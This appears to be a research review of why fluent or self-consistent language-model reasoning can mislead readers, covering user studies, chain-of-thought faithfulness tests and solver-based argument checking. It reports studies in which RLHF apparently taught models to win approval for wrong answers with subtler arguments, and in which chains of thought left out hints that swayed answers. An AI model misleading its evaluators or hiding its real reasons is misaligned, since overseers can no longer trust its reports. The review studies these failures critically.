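Two answers can agree with each other and both be far from the truth. Imel and Qi point out that a model that always answers 0.5 never violates P(A) + P(not A) = 1. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and whose probabilities are perfectly coherent. Forcing answers to agree doesn't reliably make them more accurate. Imel and Qi averaged each answer with the one implied by its opposite, which makes every pair add up to 1. When they fed the results back into their simulation, the final estimates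 were better than those from the better of the two original wordings for only one of the three models.

Mancoridis and Hitzig used medical cases with mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The models that were most consistent with themselves also repeated more of those mistakes, even after adjusting for their scores on ordinary benchmarks. Fixed misconceptions would produce this pattern, because a model with a misconception about a condition will write bad advice and then approve it. The study compares only ten models and doesn't show that misconceptions are the cause.

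The forecasting studies found the opposite, that more consistent models were more accurate, perhaps because the tests differ. A model can pass a test of writing and judging by making the same mistake in both, but to satisfy many probability constraints at once, it has to get the relative sizes of many numbers right, which is hard without some grasp of the subject.

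## What readers notice in fluent reasoning

A model that makes the same mistake every time gives consistent answers, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. A reader has to find it in the text, and fluent writing could make that harder by leading the reader to believe the conclusion, trust the model more in general, or feel less need to check. These effects can occur separately. For example, someone who thinks models are often wrong might still accept the argument in front of them.

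### Longer explanations

People are more confident in an answer that comes with a longer explanation, even when the extra words don't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct.

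In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers measured how well the participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones:

discrimination = the chance that a random right answer got a higher estimate than a random wrong one

The participants scored about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers to doubt.

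The second experiment, with the other 179 participants, varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in answers without reasons. But discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 without reasons, and the data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on discrimination as if it had one.

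Participants lowered their estimates that the model was correct when an explanation expressed doubt. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability. In those cases, participants were better at telling the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve.

Most of these participants lacked the knowledge to check the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The results may therefore not apply to arguments whose steps a reader can follow.

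People's confidence can also rise more than their accuracy when a model's answers help them. In an experiment with 1,364 participants, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) had one group answer questions before and after seeing a model's answer and its stated confidence. The group's accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, but its average confidence rose from 69% to 85%.

### Checking arguments that contain errors

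Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which are about verbal arguments. They gave 80 people ten questions each, along with answers from ChatGPT-5, and chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right. Each group of 20 saw something different:

| Participants saw | Agreed when the model was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
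|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Its answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Its answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Its answer and its own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's explanations helped people use its right answers and correct its wrong ones, which is evidence that fluent explanations don't only make errors more convincing. When the model explains a wrong answer, readers may be able to see the flaw in its argument. The three groups that saw more than an answer differed significantly in accuracy but not in average trust ratings, so belief in the model's conclusions did not vary with confidence in the model.

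Even with the model's explanation, participants failed to correct more than half of its errors. In some of these cases, they may have rejected the model's answer but chosen a different wrong one, which also counts as failing to correct it. The study had no group working without the model, so we can't tell whether its wrong answers made people do worse than they would have alone.

Explanations did not make people more accurate on visual puzzles. In another of the three studies, 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in a pattern, then saw a model's answer, and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence in their own choices, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61 after the answer and rose to 3.81 after the explanation. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the value of an explanation depends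 on the task. That is plausible, since a reader can compare a verbal explanation with a passage more easily than with a picture, but different models produced the explanations in the two tasks, which could also account for the difference.

Readers miss errors even when the subject is easy for them. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 American undergraduates checked worked solutions to school maths problems. Each judged ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error, such as a missing step or a failure to convert units. Students who read ordinary step-by-step text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and identified the wrong step 66.1% of the time.

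The students' overall score of 73.5% is hard to interpret, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. It does imply that they missed between about 18% of the errors, if they rejected every correct solution, and about 29%, if they accepted every correct solution. They missed this many even though they had been asked to look for errors and had no time limit.

Students who saw the same steps as a diagram of linked boxes did better, judging 85.6% of the solutions correctly and finding the wrong step 85.2% of the time. This is decent evidence that layout affects what people notice. But Zhou and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for accuracy, finding the wrong step and time taken, which is almost certainly a mistake. Their comparisons between pairs of formats are more credible because those figures differ.

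### Experts and labels

Experts miss errors too. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors among a system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They flagged 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They also rarely revised their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the system.

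These experts were checking ratings, not arguments, so they might do better or worse at spotting a bad inference.

Readers' alertness also depends on who they think wrote the text. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated comments containing a fallacy lower than comments without one. The gap was 1.47 points when the comments had no label and 1.28 when they were labeled as written by an AI, but only 0.42 when they were labeled as written by a person. For each of three language models, the gap varied by less than 0.2 points across the same three conditions.

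People were nearly as sensitive to fallacies in comments labelled as AI-written as in unlabelled ones. An AI-written argument may be more dangerous when a colleague passes it on as their own.

### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the part of post-training that rewards outputs people prefer. The rewards usually come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict people's ratings. If people approve of convincing wrong answers, RLHF could teach a model to produce them.

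Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two small models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. These are the shares of wrong outputs that the judges approved, on problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF:

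| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. In the first setting, the judges' overall error rate rose to 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easy to spot. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their fallacies subtler.

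The three-minute limit probably contributed to the judges' errors. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need more than ten minutes to read, so the judges had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the training. The code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information for the model being trained to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

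They then repeated the training in one of the three settings, this time with the full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the tests with human judges.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up doesn't support this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the model still did not gain reward by becoming less accurate. The newer model or one of the other changes must therefore account for part of the difference.

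The original human data still show that people who are short of time often approve persuasive wrong answers. The data are now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to write such answers, although Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

### Whether the written reasons produced the answer

A reader may also want to know why a model gave its answer, and a chain of thought appears to show this. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. The steps come before the answer, but they may not have caused it.

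*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking for the answer. If a model gives the same answer after two sentences as after ten, the last eight probably made no difference to the answer. But reasoning written after an answer is settled can still be faithful. For example, someone who knows immediately that 91 isn't prime can truthfully explain that it is 7 × 13.

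The two properties also seem to occur in different cases. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when models already strongly favoured an answer, they mostly gave that answer with or without a chain of thought. Unfaithful reasoning was more common when their initial preference was weak. An answer that doesn't depend on the written steps is therefore a poor sign that the reasoning is unfaithful.

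A hint experiment introduces a known influence and checks whether the model mentions it:

1. The tester asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say B.
2. In a new session, the tester asks the same question and adds a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, the tester looks for the remark in its chain of thought.

If the model switches to C much more often with the hint than without it, the hint is influencing its answers. A chain of thought that supports C with the facts alone probably leaves out part of why the model chose it.

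*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on three reasoning models, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. These models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, but the only hints were about what the user believed, so models may be less open about other influences. The paper also describes research showing that a model can appear faithful while omitting key factors from its reasoning, and that the problem varies sharply between model families.

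Hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is a model giving the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers. Suppose a tester asks a model whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine and, in another session, whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube. The model thinks step by step each time. If it answers yes to both and gives a different argument for each, at least one argument is bad.

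A single pair proves little, because the model might have recalled a different length for one of the rivers each time and reasoned faithfully from it. A consistent lean towards "yes" over many pairs would be better evidence of unfaithful reasoning, because something the written arguments don't mention would be pushing the model towards that answer. The study found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

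### Judging the argument by itself

A reader who only wants to know whether an argument is good may not care how it was produced. Validity depends on the premises and the conclusion, whoever or whatever wrote them. A reader can find the gap in step 3 of the proof about n² − 1 without knowing how the writer arrived at that step.

This reply works when the argument states every premise and step, as a formal proof does, and the reader can check them. It works less well when the conclusion depends on weighing considerations, because the reader can weigh only those the model mentions. Suppose a user who seems to believe that only harmful acts are wrong asks a model whether that view is defensible. The model gives three good reasons for it but leaves out a counterexample, such as a man who secretly reads a stranger's diary and harms no one. Every sentence might be true and every step reasonable,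 but a reader who checks them all will still be too confident in the view.

Wen and colleagues found that their models sometimes supported a wrong answer with fragments picked selectively from the story, which made the answer hard to reject even for judges who looked up the fragments.

If a model gave its reasons because of what the user seemed to believe, its agreement isn't independent support for the user's view, and a user who treats it as independent is counting their own opinion twice.

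### Whether people check at all

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a survey in which 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. But this general belief doesn't help readers identify which answers need checking, and a fluent answer may seem correct.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine people who were very familiar with reasoning models, and eight said they review the models' reasoning "sometimes" or "often". The researchers chose the participants for their experience, so the share is probably lower among ordinary users.

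The experiments on error detection can't show whether fluency makes people less willing to check, because participants were told to judge the answers. In Wen and colleagues' study, judges didn't put less effort into evaluating the model's outputs after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after, and their time on the programs rose slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds. They still approved more wrong outputs after RLHF, so reduced willingness to check is unlikely to explain that result.

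Spending more time checking doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found almost no correlation (0.10) between the time people spent checking claims and their accuracy. To test directly whether writing style affects people's willingness to check, a study could give them the same argument in polished or clumsy prose, let them choose whether to spend time checking it, and record how many did.

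## Writing out the premises and testing them with a solver

Readers often miss errors in fluent prose, even when told to look for them. A user can instead have a program check the logic, in three stages. The first, argument reconstruction, rewrites a passage as numbered premises and a conclusion, adding any unstated premises. The second, formalisation, translates these claims into logical notation. In the third, a solver, a program that tests formal claims, decides whether they are consistent or whether one follows from the others. Language models usually do the first two stages, where most of the errors arise.

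### The promise example in logic

The three claims about the secret promise are already separate sentences, so they only need formalising. Let Wrong(x) mean "act x is wrong", Harms(x) mean "act x harms someone", and b be the act of breaking the promise. The symbol ∀x means "for every act x", → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not".

1. ∀x (Wrong(x) → Harms(x))
2. ¬Harms(b)
3. Wrong(b)

A solver determines whether any possible situation makes all the formulas true, as *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) explains. No situation does so here, because claims 1 and 3 imply Harms(b), which claim 2 denies, so the solver reports that the claims are inconsistent. If the user deletes any one of them, it finds a situation in which the other two are true:

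| Claims kept | Situation that makes them true |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Breaking the promise harms no one and isn't wrong. |
| 1 and 3 | Breaking the promise is wrong and harms someone. |
| 2 and 3 | Breaking the promise is wrong but harms no one. |

The solver can't help the user decide which claim to give up.

To test whether a conclusion follows, the solver adds its denial to the premises and checks whether they are all consistent. For "breaking the promise harms no one, so it isn't wrong", the premise is ¬Harms(b) and the denial of the conclusion is Wrong(b). These are consistent, so the argument isn't valid as stated. Adding claim 1 makes them inconsistent, so the argument is valid with claim 1 as a premise.

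The premises need their own consistency check first, and Akinfaderin and Diallo built one into their SemEval system. Without it, the solver would accept any conclusion from the three claims about the promise, because anything follows from contradictory premises.

### Reconstructing an argument

Most arguments are less tidy. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) discuss an argument that a teacher will have to pass all the students, because those who fail would drop out and the college's board doesn't want to lose their fees. Their system adds the unstated premises that the board will act to prevent failures and that the teacher has to do what the board wants. The second is probably the weakest point in the argument, and a reader of the original could easily overlook it. Pirozelli and colleagues warn that an argument can often be represented in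 more than one way, and that the premises a model supplies may be trivial.

Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built GAAR, a system that runs all three stages in a loop. A language model looks for fallacies, writes out the premises and conclusion, and translates them into logic. A solver checks whether the conclusion follows and removes any premise that no proof needs. The model then translates the formulas back into prose, and a model acting as judge decides whether the result is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If the reconstruction fails a check, the system revises it.

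Ryu and colleagues compared GAAR with an earlier system, AAR, and with models that were only prompted. To measure faithfulness, the judge compared each other method's reconstruction with GAAR's and chose the more faithful one. The percentages exclude ties.

| Method | Valid reconstructions | Judged more faithful than GAAR's |
|---|---|---|
| GAAR | 100% | – |
| AAR | 100% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning effort | 80.8% | 48.8% |
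| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 51.7% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | 59.2% | 44.6% |

The perfect validity scores are unsurprising, since both systems keep revising until the solver accepts the argument. Validity is weak evidence of faithfulness, as AAR's arguments were always valid but usually less faithful. GAAR's lead over GPT-5.2 in faithfulness is very small. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model GAAR ran on, although its choices were right 89.5% of the time in a human check.

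Ryu and colleagues then used GAAR to reconstruct 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspaper columns, language models and other sources. On average, 41% of the premises in a reconstruction were implicit in the original argument, so the model itself wrote a large part of what the solver tests.

### Testing reconstruction separately

A benchmark of moral arguments tests reconstruction without a solver. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, took arguments from Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on three moral theories. They gave models the premises and asked for the conclusion, or gave them the conclusion and asked for the premises. The score, called F1, combines precision, the share of the model's claims that match the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer that the model finds:

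F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. But the prompt asked for *all* the conclusions the premises support, while the reference answer contained only one. A model that lists four conclusions, including the reference one, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25, for an F1 of 0.4. Models also got no credit for splitting a reference claim such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two correct halves.

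Changing the output format made a large difference. When Kierans and colleagues told the models how many premises to give, Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.49 to 0.67. Asking for only the most likely conclusion raised GPT-5.1's score but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 0.20. When all five models used the same improved format, their average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

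Kierans and colleagues conclude that much of the original shortfall came from format and framing. That seems right for the lists of conclusions, but telling the models the number of premises also gives them a real hint, and someone trying to find out what their own argument assumes wouldn't know that number. A more serious problem is that removing the source passage barely lowered the models' scores and often raised them. The models probably know these famous arguments from training, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would reconstruct an argument that a user has just written. The benchmark has no human scores for comparison, and the grading model's judgments agreed only moderately with a human grader's.

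Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use multiple choice to avoid having to grade open answers. Their ART dataset has 112,212 questions about arguments in essays, scientific papers, political debates and other texts. Each question leaves out part of an argument, such as a premise, conclusion or intermediate step, and the model picks the missing part. They tested four models and concluded that such tasks expose limits in the models' reasoning.

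All the options in ART come from the argument itself, so its questions test whether a model can tell which stated claim supports which. Finding an unstated premise is a different skill. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks that require it, in which the model either chooses between two candidate premises or writes one. It scores written premises by how close they are in meaning to a reference answer, which can penalise a model for finding a different premise that would work just as well.

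### Repairs that hide a mistake

Any argument becomes valid if someone adds the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". Ryu and colleagues add a connecting premise of this kind to arguments whose premises support the conclusion without proving it. This is a legitimate way to write such an argument down, but the solver can't then be used to judge the argument's strength, because that depends on how plausible the connecting premise is, and the solver assumes it is true.

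Charitable reconstruction can also conceal a fallacy. Suppose someone argues that every wrong act harms someone, that the baker harmed a rival by opening a better shop, and that opening the shop was therefore wrong. The argument is invalid, but a model reading it charitably might rewrite the first premise as "every harmful act is wrong." The solver would then correctly report that the rewritten argument is valid, and a user who saw only the verdict would think the original was valid too. If the model had listed the new claim as an extra premise, the user could have seen and rejected it.

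GAAR has a safeguard against this. If the language model finds a formal fallacy at the start, the system skips the validity check and reconstructs the argument as invalid. But this relies on the model to detect the fallacy, which the user wanted the solver to do.

### Translating claims into logic

Lalwani, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic*, tested formalisation on short arguments, half of them fallacious. Their system, NL2FOL, has a language model identify the claims, the things they refer to and the relevant background knowledge before it writes a formula. These are the accuracies with GPT-4o:

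| Method | Fallacies mostly from quiz websites | Fallacies from climate news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judges the argument directly | 96% | 70% |
| GPT-4o writes the formula, solver judges it | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4o writes the formula and judges it | 69% | 73% |

The solver judged the formulas better than GPT-4o did. When GPT-4o judged the original text instead, the solver was better only on the climate examples. Lalwani and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had seen the quiz examples during training. The valid arguments also came from a separate collection of sentences about everyday scenes, such as a boy on a skateboard, so a model that judges the text directly could partly separate them from the invalid ones by subject rather than by logic.

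When experts reviewed 100 of the system's errors, they traced 54 to missing or wrong background knowledge and only 13 to writing the final formula. For example, the system classed "two dogs are fighting in a field, so they are outside" as a fallacy because it had not supplied the premise that anything in a field is outside. Supplying background knowledge can also make an argument valid by adding a premise that a user might dispute. In one worked example, the system judges it valid to infer that a boy jumping on a skateboard is doing a skateboarding trick, because it adds the premise that jumping on a skateboard amounts to doing a trick.

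Translation errors matter even for syllogisms, where background knowledge plays no part. In one version of Akinfaderin and Diallo's system, a language model extracted the form of each syllogism and a solver alone gave the verdict. The model produced a usable translation for nearly every item, but only 74.7% of the verdicts were correct. This version recognised 98% of the invalid syllogisms but only 52% of the valid ones.

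The model made the error, not the solver. One premise was "There are no humans that are not made of glass", which means that all humans are made of glass, but the model wrote it as "no humans are made of glass". A mistake like this nearly always makes a valid argument invalid, because the conclusion depends on the premises fitting together exactly, but it rarely makes an invalid argument valid.

This system's "valid" verdicts were therefore much more trustworthy than its "invalid" ones. With equal numbers of valid and invalid syllogisms, these rates imply that about 96% of its "valid" verdicts and about 67% of its "invalid" ones were right. By the same reasoning, a translation error should more often hide a real conflict than create a false one. For systems that keep adding premises until an argument passes, "valid" is the less trustworthy verdict, because an invented premise can make a bad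 argument valid.

Akinfaderin and Diallo got better results by using the solver only when their five language-model classifiers split three to two, which happened for 76 of the 960 syllogisms. The solver's answer replaced the majority's on 30 of them and was correct on 19, which raised overall accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3%. In the other 11 cases, it wrongly rejected valid syllogisms.

### Checking chains of thought and company rules

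*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) also uses a solver, but to check a model's own reasoning. It translates each step of a chain of thought into formal logic and tests whether the step follows from what came before. If it doesn't, a language model looks for a supporting premise in the question, a source document or common sense. A chain passes only if every step follows from premises that don't contradict each other.

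In Feng and colleagues' example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the next step is that he is at most 18 in 2023. The step follows once the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. Feng and colleagues write that the system would report a contradiction if the step were "at most 15" instead. This is a mistake, because both limits can be true at once, as they are for a 12-year-old. The step would be unsupported rather than contradictory, and a solver would classify it correctly.

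They ran VeriCoT on chains of thought by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Questions | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts and rules | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical research | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Most chains failed, usually because the system could not find enough support for a step, and sometimes because it could not translate one. Passing was a good sign of a correct answer on the artificial problems but barely improved the odds of one on the biomedical problems. The third column measures only final answers, so it doesn't show how often the steps in a passing chain were sound.

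When Claude revised its reasoning using the checker's feedback, the pass rate on the artificial problems rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the share of correct answers fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two sets, pass rates rose by 8 to 10 points and accuracy rose by less than two points. The revisions may have made the reasoning more explicit, or only more likely to pass the check.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), where most of VeriCoT's developers work, sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks. A company supplies its rules, for example on employee leave, and the tool checks a model's answers against a formal version of those rules. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, several language models do the translating, and customers write test questions to check the translations' accuracy.

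AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is the seller's own figure, and "up to" suggests a best case. It also doesn't measure how many wrong answers the tool catches. AWS acknowledges that automated reasoning needs precise rules, can't handle ambiguous situations and is unsuitable for decisions that require human judgment. Most moral arguments can't meet those conditions, although a leave policy often can.

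### Two meanings of "harm"

A solver certifies the translation, which may not mean the same as the original. Suppose a model notices that "harm" has two senses and translates the promise example with Thwarts(x) for "act x thwarts someone's wishes" and Suffering(x) for "act x makes someone suffer":

1. ∀x (Wrong(x) → Thwarts(x))
2. ¬Suffering(b)
3. Wrong(b)

The conflict is gone, because all three formulas are true if breaking the promise is wrong and thwarts the dead friend's wishes but makes nobody suffer. The solver treats Thwarts and Suffering as unrelated symbols. It would do the same with two spellings of one word, such as "like" and "likes", an example from *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026).

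If the user meant two different things by "harm", the verdict is right and the translation has made their view clearer. If they meant suffering in both claims, the translation has hidden a real conflict. The opposite mistake, using one symbol where the user meant two things, makes the solver report a conflict that isn't there. The solver makes no error in any of these cases. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a valid proof of a mistranslated claim as a "confidently wrong certificate".

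Other translation errors are easier to describe. The checklist for judging translations in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) includes swapping who did what to whom, reversing an "if … then" and applying "not" to the wrong part of a sentence. Some sentences have no single correct translation. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out, for example, that people use "positive" to mean either "above zero" or "zero or above".

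### Checking the translation

One remedy is to translate the formulas back into prose and compare the result with the original. This would probably expose the mistake about humans and glass, because "no humans are made of glass" plainly differs from the original sentence. It could easily miss the change in the meaning of "harm", because a model might translate both Thwarts(x) and Suffering(x) back as "x harms someone", which would restore the original wording.

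Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, point out that translating a formula back into English can preserve an error made when translating the sentence into logic. They instead compare the model's formula with translations produced by a hand-written grammar of English, which doesn't use a language model. The grammar generates the possible readings of a sentence, and a solver checks whether the formula is logically equivalent to any of them. "Every student read a book" has two readings, one in which all the students read the same book and one in which they may have read different ones. FOL-Proof accepts either, because in audits that Clark and Katz cite, up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading.

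FOL-Proof abstains if the grammar can't handle a sentence or the search is incomplete. Clark and Katz report nearly perfect accuracy when it gives a verdict, and substantially worse results for translating back and for asking a model to judge the translation. This is good evidence for independent comparison, at least on sentences the grammar can handle. But the figures leave out the abstentions, and some of the test material consists of simple artificial facts and rules. FOL-Proof would probably abstain more often on arguments in ordinary prose.

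Models also often failed to correct a translation after FOL-Proof had rejected it. The repair rate was 4.8% at first and 22.8% when the model received feedback. It rose to 62.6% when the model was given the closest reading from the grammar, so more than a third of the repairs failed even with a correct formula to work from.

Comparing translations one sentence at a time is also unlikely to catch the problem with "harm", because each claim about the promise could have an acceptable translation by itself while the word changes meaning between them. A user can reduce this risk by defining the important terms before the translation begins. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a feature that partly automates this step for company rules by rewriting definitions to make ambiguous translations less common. In a philosophical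 argument, however, the definition of "harm" can decide whether there is a conflict at all, so the user should choose it, not the model.

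## Checks a user can make in plain language

Most users won't translate an argument into logic, but they can still test a model's answer about it by asking further questions in plain language. Seven such checks apply to the claims about the secret promise: (1) an act is wrong only if it harms someone, (2) breaking the promise harms no one, and (3) breaking it is wrong.

Researchers have tested one of the checks, the fresh session, fairly directly. The evidence for the other six comes mostly from experiments on the mistakes models make.

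### Ask which premises a conclusion uses

The user can number the claims and ask the model which ones its conclusion needs. For example, a model might report that claims (2) and (3) contradict each other when the contradiction also depends on claim (1). If the model lists only (2) and (3), the user can reread those two and see that they don't conflict. If it adds (1), it has corrected its report. The same question also brings out the unstated assumption in "breaking the promise harms no one, so it isn't wrong", which is that only harmful acts are wrong.

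Asking the model to list the premises it used catches false conflicts and premises that it added without saying so. It misses a bad inference from the right premises, because a model that infers "every harmful act is wrong" from claim (1) can accurately reply that it used claim (1). The list can also be wrong. A user can test it by deleting a premise that the model called necessary and asking in a new session whether the conclusion still follows. The evidence for asking about premises is indirect. Models sometimes reach a correct verdict for a bad reason, and a user who asks only for the verdict won't find out.

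### Test one step in a fresh session

A user can copy one inference and its premises into a new conversation and ask whether the inference follows. For example, the user could ask, "If an act is wrong only if it harms someone, does it follow that every harmful act is wrong?" The best evidence for this check comes from ProofGrid, where models rejected all of their own wrong steps when asked about them one at a time.

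A fresh session helps less when the user hasn't picked out a step to check. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Reviews in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than a review in a fresh session. Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the errors. The study didn't test any arguments, and Song excluded one run after failing to verify its records.

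Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a model's own reply or in the user's message, and measured

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 non-reasoning models. At that size, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in users' messages would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own replies. This seems to favour moving text to a new session, but when Tsui presented mistakes that models had made naturally as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

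*ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system for attempting open problems in mathematics. It reports that a critic with access to the earlier work accepted seven intermediate versions of an incomplete proof, while a fresh critic rejected all of them.

Singling out the step therefore probably matters more than the fresh session. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) applies the same idea to whole proofs by rewriting them as separate modules and checking each one. Any such method can miss an error between steps, such as a change in the meaning of "harm" from claim (1) to claim (2).

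### Keep the form and replace the content

A user can check a model's consistency by restating an argument with a different subject. For example, one argument says that every wrong act harms someone and the baker harmed a rival, so the baker acted wrongly. Another says that every violin has strings and this guitar has strings, so this guitar is a violin. A model that accepts the first argument and rejects the second has contradicted itself, because they have the same form.

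Swapping out an argument's subject matter while keeping its form can expose the content effect, where a model accepts a bad inference because the conclusion is believable or rejects a good one because the conclusion sounds false. Ranaldi and colleagues got better judgments by having models work out an argument's form first. This suggests that the swap would help, but they did not test users making it by hand. A user can also get the form wrong, for example by turning "only if" into "if".

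The swap doesn't help with anything that depends on meaning. It can't detect that an argument uses "harm" in two senses, and it can't show how strongly premises support a conclusion they don't prove, because that usually depends on the subject.

### Ask for a counterexample

A user can ask the model for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If the model has inferred "every harmful act is wrong" from claim (1), it might give the example of the baker who puts a rival out of business. The user can then check that case, which is often easier than assessing a general rule.

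The inference from claims (1) and (2) to "breaking the promise isn't wrong" has no counterexample. A model might still offer a supposed one, such as a case where breaking the promise upsets the friend's family. But claim (2) is false in that case, and a counterexample needs both claims to be true.

The check is good at catching implications that don't hold. In ProofGrid, models found suitable counterexamples to all of their own wrong steps, though only in formal logic. Failing to find a counterexample proves much less. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for research in economic theory, warns that a claim is not certified just because a checker fails to break it, and that a mistake shared by the proposer and the checker will go undetected. Counterexamples are also weak evidence against a generalisation that is only usually true, since exceptions are expected.

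### Ask the opposite question

The user can ask in one session whether the three claims conflict, and in another whether they can all be true. If the model answers yes both times, at least one answer is wrong. To test an implication, the user can ask about it again with the premise and conclusion swapped. For example, neither "every wrong act is harmful" nor "every harmful act is wrong" implies the other, so the model is wrong if it says that either one does.

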